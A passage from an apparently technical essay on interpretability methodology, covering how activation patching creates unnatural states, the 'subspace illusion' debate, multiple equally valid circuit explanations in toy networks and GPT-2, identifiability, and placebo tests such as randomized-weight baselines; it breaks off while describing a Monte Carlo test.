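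*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that mismatches between patched and natural activations are almost unavoidable. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). Both original points are on the edge of the disc, but the patched point (r, r) is about 1.41r from the origin, which puts it outside the disc. Patching single coordinates is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes meets this condition.

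A researcher can avoid the problem completely by replacing the activations at every position of a layer with those from another prompt of the same length. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. The resulting state is natural, but the experiment does not show which part of the layer matters. To isolate one part, the researcher has to combine it with values from a different run.

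An experiment can also need an unnatural combination of values. In the small network where H and B both copy the input, no input produces H = −1 with B = +1. Patching created that combination, and the output did not change, which correctly showed that H has no effect.

### The subspace illusion

An unnatural state becomes misleading when it affects the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ is causally disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ is dormant because it is always zero, though changing it would affect the output. The input therefore affects the output only through h₃.

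Now take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along it replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value from the other run and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ and h₃ alone. If x is 1 and the other input is 5, the sum has to rise by 4, and the patch adds 2 to each of h₁ and h₂:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
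| Ordinary, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₃ patched from 5 into 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Halfway direction patched from 5 into 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output from 1 to 5. Patching h₁ alone would change nothing downstream, and patching h₂ alone would replace a zero with a zero. Patching along the halfway direction changes the output because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ affects the output. This case resembles the earlier example in which gender appeared to control the verb, except that here h₂, the part that affects the output, is inactive on ordinary inputs. Neither patched state can occur naturally, so unnaturalness alone does not distinguish the misleading patch from the correct one. The difference is that h₃ both varies and affects the output in ordinary runs, whereas h₂ never varies in them.

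Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used a learned alignment to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name comes first. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which send the position signal, and the Name Mover Heads, which use it. But earlier work had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output.

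They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, so a 100% reduction means the average difference fell to zero. Patching along the learned direction reduced it by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the entire MLP activation increased the difference by 8%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced it by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the part that the Name Mover Heads cannot read, and patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%.

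### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for what they see as facts about how networks represent information. Natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. They apply the removal test to h₃ in the minimal network, where patching from 5 into 1 should give 5. They calculate that removing h₃'s disconnected part lowers the output to 1.8, which keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is correct.

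That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length, but patching a direction normally requires a vector of length 1. The part of h₃ that affects the output points along (0, 2, 1), and patching along this direction at unit length gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), whose output is 5, so the full effect remains. However, the misleading direction also passes the test, because the part of it that affects the output points along (0, 2, 1) too. This network outputs a single number, so only one direction can affect it. The minimal example therefore illustrates the geometry well but cannot show whether the removal test works.

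Wu and colleagues have a better case against the experimental evidence. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Both readings fit the low accuracy, but neither explains why patching the whole MLP had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. The training may have found directions that only return the other prompt's answer.

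A deeper disagreement concerns the choice of variables. In the minimal network, 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), so the sum and the difference can each be described as carrying x, with effects on the output that normally cancel. On this description, patching the sum reveals a real signal by separating it from the one that cancels it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it unlikely in GPT-2, because by their argument almost every MLP between two communicating components would then contain such a cancelling pair. Their strongest evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the MLP learned. The two camps have since moved closer, as Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of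 the original paper.

### How common unnatural states are

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. They added the average difference between two conditions to activations in Llama 3 8B, replaced 2,000 activations in the same model with an SAE's reconstructions, and swapped learned subspaces in 1,000 activations of another language model. They mainly measured this with the earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

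Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the claim, since the same v could change individual terms of the multiplication that happen to cancel. To show how an edit can do harm, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with three hidden units:

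u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network classifies an input as A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero, and otherwise as B. Inputs in class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which activate u₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₂. Inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either class-B activation changes the classification to A. But for (0, 0, 1, 0), it does so by activating u₃, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had reproduced the way the network normally recognises A.

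Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural ones. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the classification returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the edit worked by leaving the natural range. But the test does not distinguish this edit from the one that used the ordinary unit u₁, because that edited activation moves to the same point and its classification also returns to B. The network classifies this point as B even though it is the average of the two class-A activations. Checking which units become active, which they also recommend, does distinguish the two edits.

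An unnatural edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation produces class A when a context variable is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, no value of the variable up to 1 would produce the third class. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values would miss this effect.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained alignments with an added penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was above 99% either way. High accuracy therefore gives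 little indication of how natural the patched activations are.

The penalty also improved accuracy when Grant and colleagues applied an alignment to classes it had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in this accuracy. But the runs used different training objectives, which could have affected both divergence and accuracy, so the correlation does not establish that lower divergence caused the improvement. A hidden route could still be active even when divergence is lower, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

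### What a component can do and what it does

An unnatural edit can still show what a component can do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that backup heads in GPT-2 small have little effect while the Name Mover Heads are intact, but take over when a researcher ablates the Name Movers. A developer who planned to disable the Name Movers would need to know about these backups. But a backup head's effect after the ablation does not measure its contribution to ordinary answers.

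ROME edits a fact in a language model by slightly changing one MLP's output weights, for instance so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Earlier researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an edit along a single direction of the MLP's activation closely approximates ROME. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can make the model answer "Rome". That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the answer, but it does not show that the model stored "Paris" in that layer.

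A claim about what a component normally does also needs evidence from ordinary runs. The component's value should vary with the relevant property of the input, and the patch should act through later units that are also active without it. Yanovski and colleagues' suggestion also applies here. If zeros, averages and values from other prompts all have similar effects as replacements, the result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

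Changing only the prompt, as Bleher does, guarantees that the network's state is one that could occur, but it brings back the confounding that patching removes. Epidemiologists have less freedom to create impossible states, because a weight-loss trial can only use treatments that exist, and the patient's body determines everything else. Full access to a network makes the problem worse, because a researcher can write in any combination of values and search automatically for the one with the largest effect.

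Such searches tend to find exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied learned directions in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as changing the prompt. In six small models that classified film reviews, patching a single learned direction moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as patching the whole state. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the prompt, rather than to maximize its effect, removed most of the excess. They therefore compare every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. An excess does not prove that a direction is misleading, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov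 and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). The larger gap in the MLP, 46.7% against −8%, is a much clearer sign of a misleading direction.

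## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

A researcher can know exactly what happens when a component is patched and still not know how the network produces the behaviour. Much of the debate uses "identification" for both kinds of knowledge. Effect identification means determining the size of a causal effect, which patching does almost automatically. Mechanism identifiability means that only one explanation of how the network produces the behaviour fits the evidence, up to harmless relabelling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction for mediation analysis. A component's indirect effect is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified the model and the intervention. However, a large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in that component, because other components may be able to perform the same function.

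Some differences between equally faithful explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one can always produce another equally faithful circuit by changing the coordinates of an internal variable or adding a variable that does not affect the output. Explanations conflict more seriously when they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

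### Listing every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to specify which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to do this, and which neurons compute them.

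One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret its parts afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Méloux and colleagues tried every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates. The same neuron can have several labels. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs (0, 1 or 2), it computes OR when everything above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND when only values above 1.5 do. They accepted a labelling only if each neuron's label was consistent with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. On average, 535.8 labellings per circuit passed, or 45,543 in total.

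The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as in causal abstraction. The researchers counted 56 combinations of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute XOR within the depth of this network. They tested only two of them, and both mapped onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Together, the two algorithms had 159 such mappings, even after the researchers discarded those contained in larger ones.

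When the researchers trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The totals are hard to interpret as a measure of disagreement. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. But the circuit-first search also missed explanations, because it left out gates spread over several neurons and, for the larger networks, covered only the sparser circuits.

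The many counterexamples in these experiments show that a perfect score on the standard tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. But toy networks cannot show how many explanations a language model allows, because the two differ in more than size. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because each task left less spare capacity for the others. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so it could allow fewer explanations than its size suggests. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why it does.

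### Competing circuits in language models

Experiments on pretrained models give more direct evidence. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his villain, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone. This often changed the model's preferred answer, in this example from "Scar" to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Across three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

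Two such subsets need not be two mechanisms. The neurons' effects came close to adding up, so each neuron pushes the model a little towards "Simba", and any group that pushes hard enough changes the answer. If the model only slightly prefers "Scar", many groups will do. This fits the pattern Yavuz found, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory.)

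Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They treated GPT-2 as a graph of roughly 32,500 edges, each carrying the output of one component to a later one. A training procedure selected a small set of edges that could perform the IOI task with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the right name on every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Over 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them.

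Another measurement by Chen and colleagues makes doubtful their conclusion that many different mechanisms for the task are active side by side in normal operation. They ran the network with only the edges *outside* the first circuit, which include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Either way, GPT-2 does not contain two complete and independent mechanisms.

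The smallest circuit they found is also a poor guide to how the model normally works. It has three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP and head L10H7 to the output, and it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 86.7% of the time. In the full GPT-2 model, L10H7 is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logit of the right name. It probably succeeds alone because, with no input to guide its attention, it attends equally to every word and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit.

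Overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With a different search method, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to predict the correct name. Requiring circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token excluded many of the alternatives and raised the minimum overlap to 34%.

Circuits with different edges can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. In all but the smallest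 model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs each time it runs. Their tests could have missed very small differences, and they did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Overlap alone therefore cannot show whether two circuits are rival mechanisms. Determining this requires running each circuit in the conditions where the other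 was found and comparing how they behave.

### States that single patches never reach

Circuit searches can return different answers because they stop at different subgraphs. Even if everyone agrees on the components, patching them one at a time may not determine how their outputs combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyse this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* by asking which internal states an experiment can reach.

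A small case shows how it works. Component A has output a and feeds component B, which has output b. In normal running b = a, and in the clean run both are 0. Two hypotheses about the model's final output are

f₁ = a + b

f₂ = a + b + a(b − a)

| Experiment | a | b | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
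| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The extra term in f₂ is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. Patching B alone leaves a at 0, and patching A alone makes b equal to a, whatever value the researcher writes in, so no number of single patches can separate the two hypotheses. But f₁ and f₂ can give different outputs when both components change. If a = 0, raising b from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output under either hypothesis. If a = 1, it adds 1 under f₁ and 2 under f₂. A researcher who measured B's effect in the clean run and assumed it stays the same after A changes would be right under f₁ but would predict only half the actual effect under f₂.

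Kadu and colleagues calculated how much can stay hidden in this way. Suppose b is a linear function of a, and the researcher considers every cubic polynomial in a and b as a possible mechanism. Such a polynomial has ten coefficients, and single patches fix only seven independent combinations of them, leaving three (30%) undetermined. With five components, the undetermined share is 71.4%. Less can stay hidden with other connections. If a normalisation step links A to B, only terms of degree five or higher can stay hidden, and with a softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights) no polynomial term can. These results apply to idealised connections and depend on which mechanisms the researcher considers.

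In real networks, b does not follow a exactly, so single patches always provide some information about the interaction. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. For each run, they calculated the interaction term that the connection between the layers would tend to hide, like a(b − a) above. In 171 runs, the term's mean square was more than ten times larger across the states reached by patching both layers together than across those reached by single patches. This measures how visible such an interaction would be if it existed. It does not show that the networks contain one. The result is also limited because the researchers chose the analysis after inspecting the runs, many runs share prompts, and they reduced each layer's output to a single number.

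Testing for an interaction requires running the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues did this for S-Inhibition Heads and Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. They changed an S-Inhibition Head's output, forced a Name Mover's output to a chosen value, and checked whether the Name Mover's effect was the same as before the first change. In the median run, the effect differed by only 2.62% of its typical size (as a root mean square over the tested states), although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication also found small changes. However, the comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

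On these states, the two heads' contributions to the output are nearly additive, as in f₁. But the researchers fixed what the Name Mover writes, so they did not test the S-Inhibition Head's main role in the circuit, which is to influence the Name Mover. The result also does not contradict the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the Name Movers, because they changed the whole background run rather than one upstream head.

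The small interaction could not have been inferred from single patches. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict how much the Name Mover's effect would change. The model's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change.

### A formal definition

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a definition that covers all these cases. An interpretability task has three parts:

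- a set of queries about the network, with a weight for each, such as "what is the output if this activation is set to 1?"
- a set of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs or all linear probes
- an error measure, which compares an explanation's answer to a query with the network's actual answer

The score of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = E[D(q(network), q(e))]

where D is the error measure and the average is over the queries q. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. Identifiability is thus a property of the task and the network together. With single patches as the queries, f₁ and f₂ both have a score of zero if f₁ is true. Adding the joint patch to the queries leaves f₁ at zero and raises the score of f₂.

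Familiar measures fit this scheme. In a faithfulness test, each explanation is a subgraph, and the query is the model's output when everything outside that subgraph is ablated. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the queries are swaps, with an error of 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one.

The paper's worked example is a network with a backup, like the OR case in the discussion of estimands. The input X is 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1. There are four possible circuits, and each sets whatever it leaves out to 0:

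| | Ordinary run, X = 0 | Ordinary run, X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit the ordinary runs perfectly, but only the one containing both A and B also perfectly fits the interventions in the last two columns.

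Overdetermination occurs when a network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates it mainly with causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. Underspecification occurs when many models fit the same data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the one that reflects the network's computation. It mainly affects methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

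The paper recommends different remedies for the two. For overdetermination, it recommends more queries, especially targeted interventions. Restricting the explanations instead can make matters worse. In the example above, a researcher who admitted only the smallest circuits that fit the ordinary runs would exclude the correct circuit and keep two that each leave out half the mechanism. No preference for small circuits could decide between those two, because A and B play identical roles.

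To address underspecification, the researcher should restrict the admissible explanations, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. More queries of the same kind may not help if the explanations are flexible enough to fit those too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their flexible alignment maps matched an algorithm to untrained networks even on new sentences with familiar names, whereas rotations mostly did not. But a researcher who allows only rotations has to report that restriction as an assumption rather than a result.

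The division is less clear in practice. A researcher often does not know whether a tie between two explanations reflects two real pathways or an overly flexible method, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the pathways. But if some admissible explanation answers every query correctly, asking fewer queries cannot reduce the number of perfect explanations and may increase it.

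### Whether uniqueness matters

A realist thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability research should find it. A realist would conclude from the 45,543 labellings of one XOR network that the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute that there may be a true algorithm, but argues that a realist can claim to have found it only if the evidence rules out its rivals, which is the identifiability problem again.

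The realist's best answer is that many rival explanations are fragments or redescriptions of the same computation. The interchangeable copying circuits are evidence for this, and in the network with two pathways, the circuits with only A and only B are both parts of the correct one. The XOR labellings are a harder case, because a neuron cannot be both an AND gate and an OR gate under the same definition of "on". A realist could correctly say that the neuron computes a sum and that both labels are crude descriptions of it. But the researcher had the network's arithmetic before starting, so the realist needs a simpler description that is also uniquely correct. Such a description may exist for some networks and not for others.

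Pragmatists want explanations that help people predict and control a network, and see no need for a unique one. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues also see a pragmatic argument in the dispute over the subspace illusion, where Wu and colleagues defended learned directions partly on the grounds that these directions allow prediction and control.

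But rival explanations of a network have usually been shown to agree only on the tests already run. In the two-pathway network, someone who accepted the circuit with only A would expect the behaviour to stop once A was disabled, but it would continue through B. A pragmatist can respond by including every planned use among the queries. If two explanations still tie, the choice between them makes no difference to those uses. This position is coherent, but it requires knowing the uses in advance. An explanation chosen for monitoring a model could fail when someone later relies on it to edit the model.

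Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. This reduces the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether a completely different account should be dismissed because it has one extra node. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. The simplest candidate can also be misleading. If size were the only criterion, the best account of IOI in GPT-2 would be the three-edge circuit, in which a head that normally works against the right answer produces it.

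A defender of simplicity can reply that it was never meant to replace testing. The three-edge circuit is wrong on about 13% of sentences and would do worse if it had to reproduce the effects of intervening on the heads it leaves out. Simplicity is more reasonable as a way to choose among explanations that have already passed demanding tests. Even then, it is the researcher's preference and not part of the evidence, and it can leave a tie, as it does between A and B.

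### Reporting everything the evidence allows

When the data do not determine a single answer, economists can use set identification, also known as partial identification, to report every value consistent with the data and their assumptions. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop this approach.

Suppose that half of a population enrols in a training programme. Afterwards, 60% of those who enrolled have a job, compared with 40% of those who did not. The records do not show how the enrolled would have done without the programme, or how the others would have done with it, so each of these two unobserved employment rates could be anything from 0% to 100%. Overall employment would have been between 30% and 80% if everyone had enrolled, and between 20% and 70% if nobody had. The effect of the programme is therefore somewhere between −40 and +60 percentage points. Assuming that the programme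 never keeps anyone from having a job narrows the range to between 0 and +60. If enrolment had been random, the range would narrow to a single value, +20. Comparing these ranges shows how much of the conclusion comes from the records and how much from each assumption.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that when the evidence supports several mechanisms equally, researchers should report all of them rather than whichever one their method happened to return. For the two-pathway network with only ordinary runs, they would report that the A circuit, the B circuit and the combined circuit all fit.

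The same can be done with predictions. In the case with f₁ and f₂, the extra term could have any strength λ:

f = a + b + λa(b − a)

Single patches are compatible with every value of λ, so the predicted output for a = 1 and b = 0, which is 1 − λ, could take any value. If the researcher assumes that λ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the prediction is between 0.9 and 1.1. As with the training programme, the width of the range shows how much the prediction depends on the assumption.

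Sets of mechanisms are much harder to report than ranges of numbers. Two endpoints describe a range completely, but nobody can summarise 45,543 gate labellings so briefly, and nobody can list all the candidates in a language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This gives a more stable result than one run, but it covers only the circuits that the algorithm tends to find, whereas an economist's bounds cover every possibility that the assumptions permit. In Chen and colleagues' IOI search, the circuits from 20 runs without the overlap penalty used 6,560 different edges in total, compared with 7,382 with the penalty, so the ordinary search had missed some edges that working circuits can use.

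An economist often cannot narrow the range any further, but an interpretability researcher with access to the weights can look for an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and run it. Setting a to 1 while holding b at 0 distinguishes f₁ from f₂ in one run.

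## Placebo tests and negative controls

Some interpretability methods return an explanation even when a network has learned nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, for example, found alignment maps that perfectly matched an IOI algorithm to language models with random, untrained weights. Economists and epidemiologists check for this fault by rerunning an analysis where the claimed effect should be absent. Economists usually call this a placebo test, and epidemiologists call the variable they substitute a negative control.

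### Placebo tests in studies of people

Before Ukraine's 2014 election, transmitters in south-west Russia broadcast pro-Russian television news into Ukraine. Peisakhin and Rozenas found that precincts with a stronger signal gave more votes to pro-Russian parties, after adjusting for factors such as distance from Russia. The news may have changed votes, but the signal may also have been stronger in places that already favoured Russia, perhaps because of where the broadcaster put its transmitters.

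*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) uses this study to illustrate three types of placebo test. A placebo treatment test replaces the news signal with the signal for Russian sports channels, which came from different transmitters and presumably did not affect votes. A placebo population test keeps the news signal but replaces the population with Ukrainians who had satellite television and did not rely on the transmitters. Signal quality did not predict support for the pro-Russian side in either test. A placebo outcome test replaces the vote with something the broadcasts could not have changed, such as the share of Russian speakers in the precinct beforehand. If precincts with a stronger signal had more Russian speakers even after the adjustments, they were probably not comparable with the others.

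An estimate is the sum of the true effect, any bias and sampling error. A placebo analysis is meant to remove the true effect and keep the bias, so an estimate clearly different from zero points to a bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) takes two conditions from a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and co-authors: the substitute must have no causal link to the other variable in the analysis, and it must share the suspected bias. Suppose the broadcaster had aimed its news transmitters at sympathetic districts but placed its sports transmitters at random. The sports signal would not share the bias, so the placebo test would miss it, however large the bias in the main result.

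A placebo test can also be too weak to be useful. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that a test is informative only if it fails more often for a biased design than for a sound one. Suppose it fails 5% of the time for a sound design and 80% of the time for a biased one. If the two were equally likely before the test, a pass makes a sound design 4.75 times as likely as a biased one (0.95/0.20). If the sample is so small that the test detects the bias only 10% of the time, a pass makes a sound design only 1.06 times as likely as a biased one (0.95/0.90).

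Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) describes a related mistake, which is to conclude that a design is sound because the main effect is statistically significant and the placebo effect is not. Suppose the main estimate is 10 and the placebo estimate is 5, each with a standard error of 4. Only the main estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 5 with a standard error of about 5.7, so half of the main effect could easily be bias. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's caveats, adds that a biased design can pass the test if two opposing biases cancel, and that a control can fail for reasons other than confounding, such as measurement error.

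Using many negative controls gives a better picture of how a method behaves when there is no effect. Bots and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers collected drugs that should not cause the outcome under study, 37 in one application and 67 in another, and estimated an "effect" for each. The researchers then compared the estimate of interest with the spread of these estimates instead of with zero. Interpretability researchers can do much the same, but they can build their comparison cases instead of searching for them.

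### Testing whether a method is specific

A placebo test in interpretability usually checks whether a method reports a finding only for networks that have the claimed mechanism, or would report one for any network. It is usually not needed to detect hidden confounding, because patching already rules that out. The comparison case, or null, should lack the mechanism but otherwise resemble the original as closely as possible. The researcher also has to repeat the whole analysis on the null, including any search or training, because those steps may produce the spurious finding.

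The three types of placebo test have close counterparts in mechanistic interpretability. A network with random weights is a placebo population, an edit of the same size in a random direction is a placebo treatment, and performance on an unrelated task is a placebo outcome. The extra sentence about the subject in Wang and colleagues' IOI experiment was also a placebo treatment, because it lengthened the prompt without repeating the indirect object.

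*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested, it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

The paper reports a similar result with BERT, an early Google language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The randomized model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its token vectors were averaged over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

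Correcting for the number of correlations would remove the first finding. The probe, however, probably succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors still depends on which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" is more common in negative reviews. Beating random guessing is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about sentiment.

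### The Monte Carlo test

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones directly:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Re-draw the weights at random B times, and run the same method on each random network.
3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

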